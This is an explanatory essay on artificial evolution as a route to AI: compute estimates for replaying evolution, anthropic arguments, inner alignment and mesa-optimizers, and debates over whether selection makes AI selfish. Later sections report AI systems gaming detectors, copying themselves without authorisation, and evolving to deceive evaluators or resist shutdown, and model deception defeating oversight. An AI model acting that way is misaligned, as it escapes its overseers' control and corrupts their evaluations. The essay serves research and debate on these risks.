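Much of what evolution developed is unnecessary in a computer simulation. Simulated animals don't need a working cell chemistry, for example, because computers run on electricity. Bacteria and similar organisms, which number more than 10^30, would dominate any count of all living things, but leaving them out doesn't lower the estimate of 10^37, which already excludes them because they have no neurons.

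The remaining savings come from making the animals' evolution more efficient. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and often worked against it. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to be useful. Much of the selection was on unrelated traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could avoid much of this waste, but they can't say whether that would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It would have to save about 18 orders of magnitude to reduce the replay with very simple neurons to the amount of computation used to train Grok 4.

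Two of their suggestions face problems already seen in smaller experiments. The first is to select directly for intelligence through a series of gradually harder tests. The right series would save an enormous amount of computation, but selecting for higher scores can move a population away from the goal, and nobody knows which abilities lead to general intelligence. The second is to use shorter tests that don't simulate an animal's whole life. This works well for walking, but it's less clear that it works for intelligence.

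Whether the project is feasible can depend on how long each agent is tested. Suppose a designer evolves a million agents at a time, each with a human-sized brain of about 10^11 neurons, and simulating one neuron for one second takes 1,000 operations. Simulating the whole population for one second then takes 10^20 operations.

- If each test lasts ten seconds, a generation takes 10^21 operations. The computation that trained Grok 4 would pay for 500,000 generations, which is more than our ancestors had since they separated from those of chimpanzees.
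- If each agent needs 20 years of experience before anyone can tell how intelligent it is, a generation takes about 6 × 10^28 operations. A single generation would then take more than a hundred times the computation of Grok 4's training.

A ten-second test can show whether a creature falls over, but not whether it can learn a language or a trade, the kinds of ability that make human intelligence useful. A designer could instead test a trait that is quicker to measure and usually accompanies these abilities, but evolution might then improve that trait without improving the abilities.

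### Bodies and worlds

So far the calculation covers only brains. Real animals had bodies and lived in a physical world, so neither had to be simulated. In an evolutionary simulation, the computer must also calculate whatever the agents sense and touch.

The computation needed depends on how realistic the simulated world must be. Simulating every particle is infeasible. Using robots in the real world would avoid simulating physics, but Shulman and Bostrom note that robots operate in real time, so important evolutionary developments might take millions of years. They expect a simpler artificial world, built to reward abstract reasoning, to work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but it relies on a guess about which parts of nature mattered, and evolution in the simple worlds tried so far has mostly reached a plateau.

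Complex simulated environments may be worth the computation they require. Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* describes an experiment by Joshua Auerbach and Josh Bongard in which more complex terrain led to more complex bodies. The simulated creatures only had to cross ridged, icy ground, yet evolving them took the equivalent of one processor running for 100 years.

### Winfield's energy estimate

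Winfield, a roboticist, doubted that artificial evolution could lead to human-level AI, and in 2014 he tried to support this view by estimating the energy it would take. He estimated that living things have captured a total of about 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules from sunlight, which is an upper bound on the energy it took to evolve humans. (Humanity used 539 exajoules in 2010.) At the efficiency of an H100, the replay of evolution with very simple neurons would use about 20 times this upper bound.

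To get a lower bound, Winfield counted only our direct ancestors, in seven stages from single cells to early humans. He multiplied the energy each individual used before reproducing by the number of individuals and generations, and got about 8,000 exajoules. But every total in his table is ten times what his inputs give, so the result should be about 800 exajoules. Both figures leave out the plants and insects that our ancestors depended on, and Winfield argues that nobody can know how much of the rest of life was necessary.

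For artificial evolution he used a simple formula:

energy = generations × population × energy to simulate and test one creature

Winfield's *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence* puts the last factor at 0.1 exajoules for a creature with a brain as complex as ours. Multiplying by a million to cover generations, population, other species and failed runs gives 100,000 exajoules, or nearly 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate.

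Both of those numbers are close to guesses. In Winfield's example, evolving a simple robot controller takes 100,000 tests of about 90 joules each. He estimates that a creature with as many connections between neurons as a human would take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy. That comes to at most about 10^14 joules per test, a thousandth of the 0.1 exajoules he uses. Longer tests could explain the difference, but he doesn't show the calculation. The factor of a million, on the other hand, is probably far too low, because it is only ten times the number of tests for the simple robot.

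### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known later estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra wanted to predict when anyone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological quantities, called anchors, as rough guides to the computation required, and the evolution anchor was the largest.

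Nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 operations per second, and that about 10^21 of them were alive at a time. The total is:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 worms × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give an estimate about 3,000 times as large. The insects they include have far larger brains than worms and together do about 100 times as much computation. The other animals they include raise that tenfold, and the longer period of evolution they simulate accounts for the remaining factor of about three.

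Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, and thought it about 90% likely that this much computation or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. One reason was AlphaStar, a program that played the computer game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10^23 operations, equivalent to a hundredth of a second of evolution by her estimate. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. She also thought that natural populations were much larger than a search for intelligence requires, and that animals' survival depended too much on luck.

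Her smallest anchor was the computation in one human life. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second does about 10^24 by the age of 32. The evolution anchor is 10^17 times larger, which is roughly how much more computation developing AI would take if it had to repeat evolution rather than only the learning in one person's life.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra had counted the computation needed to simulate brains but not their environment. He compared two possible environments. The game Minecraft runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might be too much for any current supercomputer.

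Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to quantify this and other criticisms. They calculated that running either Minecraft or a simulation of the atmosphere for a billion years would add roughly 10^28 to 10^30 operations, which is negligible compared with 10^41. But this assumes that all 10^21 worms share one world. Running Minecraft takes as much computation as running the brains of 50 million worms, so if each world held fewer worms than that, the worlds would take more computation than the brains. The problem nearly disappears for an agent with a human-sized brain, which takes 2,000 times as much computation as Minecraft.

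Other critics based their estimates on physics. Meandering Moose, a pseudonymous critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, proposed simulating the molecules of every living thing and its surroundings, which would take about 10^60 operations. Ege Erdil treated Earth as a computer powered by sunlight and estimated 10^45 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt adjusted his method by assuming that this energy was used no more efficiently than in a human body, which gave 2 × 10^40. They call this an upper bound, but it applies only to the computation nature can have done. They acknowledge that simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself.

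Cotra's overall forecast was too slow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected the effective computation behind AI to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mostly because training methods improved much faster than Cotra assumed. The evolution anchor, which was the highest, had little to do with the error, since removing the highest and lowest anchors would barely change the forecast.

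### Why our own existence is weak evidence

All these estimates assume premise 2, that one replay would be enough. The fact that intelligence evolved here supports this assumption less than it seems to, because, as Standish pointed out, we could only have arisen on a planet where it did.

Shulman and Bostrom call this an *observation selection effect*, because planets where intelligence didn't evolve have nobody to observe the failure. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, but in either case, everyone who wonders which is true would live on a planet where it evolved.

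Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such situations. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, ten people come into existence, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people do, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of them knows all this and learns that their room number is between 1 and 10.

- The **self-sampling assumption** tells people to reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers who actually exist, such as all the people in the rooms. Before seeing the number, heads and tails are equally likely. But everyone has a low number after heads and only 1% do after tails, so seeing a low number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.
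- The **self-indication assumption** adds that people should take their own existence as evidence that many observers exist. Before seeing the number, tails is 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people. The low number then cancels this out, and heads and tails end up equally likely.

The self-sampling assumption leaves open how often intelligence evolves. If the group sampled from is all evolved intelligent beings, every one of them finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rare such planets are.

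The self-indication assumption instead makes easy evolution overwhelmingly likely, because easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many observers like us. No realistic amount of biological evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no data. The assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist. Evolution could still be somewhat difficult under this assumption, because a few advanced civilisations might simulate most of the observers who exist. Intelligence could then be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

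### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Under the self-sampling assumption, we can make progress by looking at evidence that the observation selection effect didn't guarantee we would find. One example is whether anything like our intelligence evolved in other animals, since we were bound to find it only among our own ancestors.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists call such independent origins *convergent evolution*. These cases are good evidence that getting from a simple nervous system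 to a fairly clever animal doesn't take extraordinary luck.

The separate evolution of intelligence in several species is weaker evidence about the steps leading to their common ancestor and the later steps to human-level intelligence. That ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once, and it may have had some other rare feature that all its clever descendants needed. No second species has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by getting there first. A crow's kind of intelligence might also be a dead end, just as a chess program is a dead end for anyone trying to build a machine that can do other things.

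The timing of evolution provides a second clue. Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, and humans appeared after roughly 80% of that. The physicist Brandon Carter thought this suggested that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should probably have found ourselves earlier in Earth's history. It would be a strange coincidence if it usually took about as long as a planet stays habitable. The remaining possibility is that it usually takes far longer, and evolved in time on Earth only by chance.

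The timing of intelligence on Earth also limits how many lucky steps its evolution can have required. A step is *hard* if it would normally take longer than a planet's whole habitable period. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps in order, then among planets where it evolves in time, the share where it does so within the first 80% of the period is about 0.8^*n*. For seven steps that is 21%, so Earth would be somewhat early but not remarkable. For 100 steps it is about two in ten billion. The evidence is therefore consistent with a handful of hard steps but not with hundreds. By the same reasoning, our ancestors probably passed at most one hard step in the 6 million years since they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees.

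The timing of the steps doesn't show how hard each one was. Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Among the people who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will have taken about the same time, because anyone who needed more than an hour failed. A few hard steps could therefore still make intelligence extremely rare.

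Erdil, as summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates that the selection effect increases the computation needed to repeat evolution by up to six orders of magnitude. The effect adds nothing if the abilities that matter all developed in the last 10 million years.

Unlike a planet, a simulation can be saved and resumed from a saved copy. Suppose there are three hard steps, and a run has a one in 1,000 chance of passing each. Starting from scratch every time would take about a billion runs, while saving the population after each success and continuing from there would take about 3,000 single-stage runs. But the designer has to recognise that a step has happened, and an early neuron or a slightly better way of learning might not stand out at the time. Starting with neural networks is safer because it skips the origin of neurons, which might have been one of the hard steps.

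### What present AI changes

AI systems have become highly capable without simulating evolution. Early in 2026, Astral Codex Ten described them as moving through tasks that take a person hours and approaching those that take a full day. They have since passed that mark. Grok 4's training used about as much computation as 500 human brains perform by the age of 32. On Cotra's estimate, that would be enough to repeat about 50 seconds of evolution.

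Some of the extra computation that evolution used may still have been necessary. Language models learn from text by people whose brains had already evolved and whose cultures had accumulated knowledge for thousands of years. Gradient training on that text starts from the results of evolution, so the computation it uses is only weak evidence of how much it would take to produce intelligence without them.

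The success of gradient training supports the argument from problem difficulty much better than our own evolution could. If gradient training had failed, people would still have been here to see it fail, so its success is not subject to the selection effect that applies to our evolution. But it also makes the argument from evolutionary algorithms less important. Even if premise 3 became true, few developers would choose to replay evolution when a method that needs far less computation already works.

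It is unclear whether the evolutionary route offers anything that justifies its extra computation. It might find abilities that nobody has ever written about, and Clune hopes that a search could keep what mattered in evolution while skipping most of the computation. But where gradients are available, evolution strategies learn much less from each trial than gradient methods do, and a replay full of simulated animals might also be morally wrong. A practical test would be to take a trained model, use equal amounts of computation to evolve one copy and train another further, and compare the two on problems that human writing doesn't already solve.

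## Where the comparison with biological evolution holds and fails

Evolutionary search uses the same basic loop as biological evolution, but the parts of the loop differ a great deal.

| | Biological evolution | Evolutionary search in software |
|---|---|---|
| **What offspring inherit** | DNA, usually with at most one lasting error per 10 billion letters copied | Weights, code or any other file, copied exactly apart from the mutations that the program adds |
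| **Learning within a lifetime** | Stays out of the genes, though animals can learn from one another | Offspring can inherit it if the program copies trained weights |
| **Population size** | Fewer than 10 million humans before farming, but about 10^19 insects of all kinds | Often tens to thousands, and about a million in a few cases |
| **Recombination** | Usually two parents of one species, though bacteria also exchange genes across species | Any number of parents from any lineage |
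| **Speed** | From about 20 minutes per generation in fast bacteria to decades in humans | From seconds for a simple walker to hours for a coding agent |
| **Who sets the environment** | Nobody, although organisms change it for one another | A designer, or a program working within a designer's limits |

The most important difference in practice may be that AI systems can inherit what their predecessors learned. A child has to learn to speak from the beginning because egg and sperm cells don't carry the changes that learning made in the parents' brains. A trained network is a file, so a program can copy everything it has learned. POET did this when it started a new obstacle course with a copy of a trained walker. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI can also improve by design, without needing a useful mutation.

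Recombination in software can weaken selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI developers constantly borrow improvements from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. A gene for speed spreads among gazelles because its carriers leave more descendants, but a better training method can be adopted by rival companies within months and spreads whether or not the company that invented it does well.

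### Is a genome like code or like a trained network?

People often compare evolution with the training of a neural network, since both are automatic processes that can produce a system nobody designed in detail. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he proposes a different one:

- A genome resembles the code that engineers write to train and run a system.
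- Learning within a lifetime resembles training.
- An adult's way of thinking and acting resembles the trained system.

Evolution has no counterpart in this list, because engineers do its job when they write the code.

Byrnes expects general AI to have at most two of the three features that the comparison with evolution suggests. First, people run an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one, much as evolution found the human brain. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people don't know how the result works. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, just as a person can work on a hard question without further evolution.

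One of his reasons is the history of engineering. The people who built the first flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics and tested their ideas, rather than running an automated search through thousands of generations of wings. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms. Even AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, used a complicated learning algorithm that people had written, except perhaps for the values of some settings.

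Byrnes's other main reason is the computing time the search would take. Automated search works best for algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs is a good example, because it needs a huge amount of information about what trucks look like but can run a thousand times a second, so a million tests take 17 minutes. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few fairly simple principles, but running it may take a week on a supercomputer, and a million such tests in a row would take about 19,000 years. Byrnes also expects an algorithm found by blind search to run far more slowly than one people understand, because nobody could optimise it properly.

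This is a strong argument against evolving a learning algorithm from nothing, and it agrees with the estimates of what a replay of evolution would require. It fits today's language models less well. Engineers wrote their training code, as Byrnes expected, but gradient training produced the procedures inside the network, which people understand only in part. The finished model can also answer questions without further training. Byrnes sets aside GPT-3's ability to learn from earlier parts of a text because he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for general AI. The much greater abilities of later language models make his position harder to defend.

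In AI development, engineers may share evolution's role with the AI systems themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) observes that AI systems already play a substantial part in designing their successors.

Both comparisons are useful, but for different methods.

| Method | What designs the learner | What happens in a "lifetime" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training | Engineers | Training sets the weights |
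| Evolved starting weights, then reward-based training | Evolution, within an algorithm that engineers wrote | Training adjusts the inherited weights |
| Clune's proposed AI-generating algorithms | Mostly an outer search | Agents learn in environments that the search generates |
| Evolved networks with fixed weights, as in the worlds of Bejjani and colleagues | Nothing, because the agents don't learn | The agent acts on inherited behaviour |

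Byrnes's comparison fits the first row, while the view of evolution as an outer search that produces learners fits the second and third. An agent with fixed weights is more like an insect acting on instinct than a person, and it is a poor guide to how people or language models acquire their abilities.

### Selected for one thing, wanting another

The choice of comparison matters because of an argument about goals:

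1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants.
2. It produced brains that pursue goals, such as sweet food, sex and the respect of other people.
3. Pursuing these goals used to result in descendants. Now people use contraception, and many choose not to have children.
4. So a process that selects for one result can produce a mind that wants something else, and the difference may stay hidden until circumstances change.
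5. AI developers also select systems by a score, so the systems may come to want something other than the score.

An animal can't work out how a berry will affect its number of grandchildren. Heylighen (2026) explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that animals instead evolved *vicarious selectors*, inner signals that take the place of natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The signal only has to be right often enough, and it can go wrong when the surroundings change.

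*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard terms for this argument. A *base optimizer*, such as gradient training or evolution, searches for a system that does well on a *base objective*. If the system it finds also searches through possible actions for those that serve some goal, that system is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is Greek for "below"), and its goal is the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever goal happened to produce good results in training, not a goal that anyone wrote.

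Their simplest example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and its training scores can't distinguish the two. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that learned to look for red things will navigate skilfully to the furniture.

The red-door agent learned the wrong goal even though its score was right, which Hubinger and colleagues call a failure of *inner alignment*. When evolutionary search exploits a score that doesn't match what the designer wants, the failure is one of *outer alignment*. A perfect fitness function would prevent only failures of outer alignment.

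Not everything that selection shapes has a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in because somebody designed it to, but it has no goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues think most organisms, including plants, just follow rules that evolution has selected. They don't expect the comparison with evolution to survive "intense scrutiny", but offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can occur.

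Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely much more on the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to energy-rich foods, and people now satisfy it with sucralose, which provides almost no energy. Somebody who knew only that natural selection favoured well-fed humans could hardly have predicted sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wants of a very powerful AI would be just as hard to predict from its training, and that most things it might want would leave no room for people.

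### Replies to the argument about goals

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that gradient training differs from evolution in the ways that matter here. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and related essays, he argues that evolution never shaped anyone's wants directly. It changed genomes, which set up how a brain learns and its built-in rewards, and each person's wants then developed over a lifetime. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify the strength of each of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections. Gradient training, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour.

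Pope also rejects the idea that humans trained in one environment and then moved to another. People who buy ice cream today grew up with it, found it rewarding and learned to want it. A Stone Age human and a modern one are more like two networks trained on different data than like one network before and after its release.

If Pope is right, sucralose looks like a case of people exploiting a flawed reward. The built-in reward for sweetness was a poor stand-in for nutrition, and people learned to get the reward without the nutrition. The example therefore doesn't show that a learner with a good reward would develop unrelated wants, which is what it is supposed to illustrate.

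This reply considerably weakens human evolution as evidence about gradient training, but it doesn't affect the red-door example, which never depended on evolution. Byrnes, like Pope, prefers to compare training with learning within a lifetime, but he still expects very difficult inner alignment problems. Human evolution can't settle what a trained system pursues, so developers have to find out by studying such systems.

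A different reply is that language models have no goals of the relevant kind. Heylighen argues that living things have values because they must sustain themselves or die, whereas a language model produces text for people, gets its goals from their prompts, and picks up human values from its training text. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry draws the same contrast between two meanings of "goal": the lasting drives of an evolved creature, and the narrow targets of a program that does nothing until someone prompts it.

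The contrast explains why a language model needn't have an animal's drives, but it is less reassuring about what the model might do. Human writing is full of people who lie and fight to survive, and Boudry accepts that models can imitate them. Imitating such a character could lead an agent to actually copy itself to another computer. Longer tasks also make it harder to argue that a model's targets are always narrow.

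Pope's objections have much less force against AI that really is evolved, though this depends on what evolves.

- **Networks tuned by evolution strategies.** These belong with gradient training. The search changes the very weights that produce the behaviour.
- **Evolved learners with a reward that people wrote.** In the experiment with 150 agents, a single designer's reward guided both the agents' learning and the choice of parents. This leaves less room for a mismatch than there was in human evolution.
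- **Evolved learners with evolved rewards.** This is the closest match to human evolution. The designer's score acts only on the inherited description, and each agent's wants develop later from rewards that nobody wrote. The score could be perfect and the agents could still want something else.
- **Survival-only selection.** Here there is no designer's score for the agents to depart from, and any match between their goals and what people want would be a coincidence.

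The more of the work a designer leaves to evolution, then, the more seriously the designer should take the human example.

### Hendrycks's argument about selfishness

The concern so far has been that selection might produce goals unrelated to the score. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection will tend to produce selfish goals. His argument is about the whole population of AI systems in the economy, including those trained entirely by gradients, rather than a laboratory simulation.

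He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means behaving in ways that spread one's own information at the expense of others, whether or not one intends to. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals, which accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths. The behaviour spread because lions that did this left more offspring.

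For the first premise, Hendrycks points out that AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and selection. Competition then creates selection pressure. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes do better, and businesses will copy the more successful agents.

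A trait can come to dominate a population even if its advantage is small. Suppose half of all agents obey the law and half break it, and in each generation businesses make 5% more copies of each lawbreaker than of each law-abiding agent. After 100 generations, the lawbreakers outnumber the others by 1.05^100, or about 130 to one. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually take minutes or less, so 100 of them needn't take long.

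He expects the usual sources of cooperation to fail between AI and humans. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems aren't related to humans. Animals also help partners who can return the favour, but humans may eventually have little to offer AI systems.

In the 2019 paper that proposed AI-generating algorithms, Clune warns that simulated worlds built on competition could produce agents inclined to deception and violence. Agents have already evolved to attack others in simple worlds where they benefit from eating their victims, but these agents are small neural networks, so their behaviour supports only limited conclusions.

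### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They treat those conditions as a minimum and argue that processes that meet them can be more or less Darwinian. This idea comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations along several dimensions. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, small random changes accumulate, parents pass traits only to their own offspring, and success depends on those traits. AI development instead involves large planned changes and a lot of borrowing between lineages.

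Boudry and Friederich consider who does the selecting to be the most important dimension. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many gentle, obedient breeds. A dog that bites people is likely to be put down or kept from breeding, so aggression reduces its fitness. Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction. AI is domesticated by that test, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving mutated copies of itself.

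They accuse Hendrycks of using two definitions of natural selection. He uses the minimal one, which includes breeding, to show that selection acts on AI. He then uses what biologists know about blind selection, which excludes breeding, to predict selfishness. This is a good objection to the argument's logic, because the premise that selection produces selfishness isn't true of selection in general.

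Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection, arguing in an appendix that people nominally in control often have little choice. If a company must select whatever is most competitive or go out of business, he sees no useful difference between its choices and natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about crashes and regulators enforce standards. Pan Am's failure to prevent the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy.

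Suppose that people find and delete 10% of the lawbreaking agents in each generation. The lawbreakers' growth relative to the law-abiding agents is then 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and after 100 generations the law-abiding agents outnumber them by about 290 to one. Deleting just under 5% would be enough to cancel their advantage. So Hendrycks is right that competition can favour bad behaviour, and Boudry and Friederich are right that selection by people can reverse this. The outcome depends on how large the advantage is and how much of the behaviour people catch.

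Agents that hide their behaviour are harder to catch. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that deceives its breeders to protect itself must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. A gradual Darwinian build-up would require each generation to become slightly more deceptive without the developers ever reacting effectively. But selection can favour misleading behaviour without any selfish motive. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the detector's markers needn't have cared about its own survival.

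They also stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because danger can come from what the breeders want. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

### When the worry returns

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision, vary, and compete for computing time and money. Such systems could evolve to seek power and resist being switched off. They call this *going feral*, and it could happen by accident or because somebody deliberately set up such a contest. They quote an imaginary example from computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled jungle fight for control of a factory, and the winners get to build more robots like themselves.

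Domingos's jungle selects only for survival, as Tierra did, but with better hardware. Evolutionary search is a form of breeding when a designer scores the candidates, so the argument from domestication applies if the score penalises the right things. It doesn't apply to a world without scores, because there is no breeder. Tierra's tiny programs were harmless, but if a survival-only world produced general intelligence, it would do so under the conditions that Boudry and Friederich consider dangerous.

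(They add that superintelligent systems free of human control might plan their own evolution instead of submitting to blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian, though not necessarily better for people.)

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels reopened the debate in April 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think AI is moving towards the second. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers their main objections to the comparison with domestic animals:

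- **Intelligence.** People breed cows for milk, which doesn't make cows harder to control, but they select AI for intelligence, which might. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players and are no harder to control than before. That is true, but a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it says little about agents that can write and run code.
- **Many selectors.** Anybody can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, which looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred in different directions without a central plan. Their animals couldn't spread across the world in an afternoon, however.
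- **Resistance.** Imperfect attempts to eliminate an evolving AI would favour the copies that escape, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and thinks feral AI will probably appear at some point. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry classes it as breeding, because people chose the benchmarks that decide which agents reproduce. He is clearly right about who selects, but unlike cattle, the agents can change the evidence on which that selection depends.

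In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the problem, but a billion uses would bring about 1,000 disasters. Boudry's answer is that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years. That is true, but an AI system, unlike a single dog, can do harm in a million places at once.

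Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that this behaviour didn't evolve. But self-copying is one of the main abilities a feral population would need, so these experiments make Boudry and Friederich's exception more relevant than it was when they wrote.

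Despite this, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. How close the danger is remains in dispute. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds that regulators could use to determine when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

Two mathematical models examine what happens while people still control reproduction. In Harris's model, AI systems design their own descendants and people decide how much computing power each one gets. If deceiving the evaluators adds to a system's fitness, selection favours deception along with real ability. For example, if fitness is ability plus deception, an honest system with an ability of 9 loses to one that scores 7 for ability and 5 for deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward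 for fooling people, although evolved programs have also exploited many automatic tests.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats alignment as a service to people that reduces an AI system's own replication. If people reward aligned and self-directed systems equally, selection never favours alignment, because only the aligned systems lose replication by it. Alignment can survive if people direct enough of their rewards to the systems that are really aligned. People must therefore be able to identify those systems, and in Harris's model deceptive systems evolve to defeat that ability.

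## Whether simulated generations avoid ethical costs

Natural selection is a brutal way to produce intelligence, so it seems much better to run it on creatures that can't feel anything. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Selection works through failure on a huge scale. Most candidates die early or leave no offspring.
2. In living animals, this causes a great deal of suffering.
3. Simulated creatures don't suffer.
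4. Running the simulation harms nobody else.
5. So simulation can get the results of selection without the ethical cost.

Premise 1 is slightly too strong, since bacteria with plenty of food can evolve without any of them dying young. But premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny for animals, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the other two.

### What simulation can spare animals

Suppose someone ran the loop that evolves walking creatures on mice, keeping 60 of 300 in each generation and killing the other 240. A thousand generations would kill 240,000 mice and take 250 years at four generations a year. In software, a thousand generations might take an afternoon. Gershenson (2009), in *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, points out that a digital organism's death is physically a change in the computer memory that encoded it.

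Simulation can also spare wild animals. Bejjani and colleagues note that controlled experiments on large natural ecosystems risk harming or displacing the populations there. Their main beach experiment tested whether a sense of direction helps agents find food, and 20 of its 40 simulated populations died out. An ecologist would not get permission to wipe out that many populations of real animals for the same purpose. John reports that this line of research could eventually supply "virtual lab rats" for experiments on intelligent behaviour.

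The argument is strongest for such experiments, where simulation does avoid harm, but it applies only to questions whose answers carry over from the simulation. A grid world may show that large populations survive early disasters better than small ones, but predicting how a new predator will affect the fish in a particular lake still requires studying fish.

How much suffering a simulation prevents also depends on what people would have done without it. They would realistically have used gradient training rather than bred animals for a billion years. Gradient training doesn't require generations of creatures to die, so compared with it, an evolutionary simulation prevents no animal suffering, and it adds suffering if its own creatures can suffer.

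### Was natural evolution worth its suffering?

In *Was Evolution Worth It?*, the philosopher Guy Kahane estimates that quadrillions of animals have suffered over hundreds of millions of years. Many species produce huge numbers of young and invest little in each. If a pair of frogs lays 2,000 eggs and the population stays the same size, about 1,998 of the young die without breeding, often very early, from hunger, disease or predation. Kahane thinks that if such animals can feel, their lives almost certainly contain more suffering than pleasure.

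Pain evolved because it leads animals to avoid injury. Selection cannot remove the pain of dying, because that pain usually makes no difference to how many offspring an animal leaves.

Kahane answers his own question with a hesitant, conditional yes. He doubts that anything humans have done so far outweighs that suffering. But he thinks that without evolution there would have been no minds and so nothing of value, and that every realistic course of evolution would have involved suffering on a similar scale. If the future turns out well enough, people can regard the suffering as a necessary evil.

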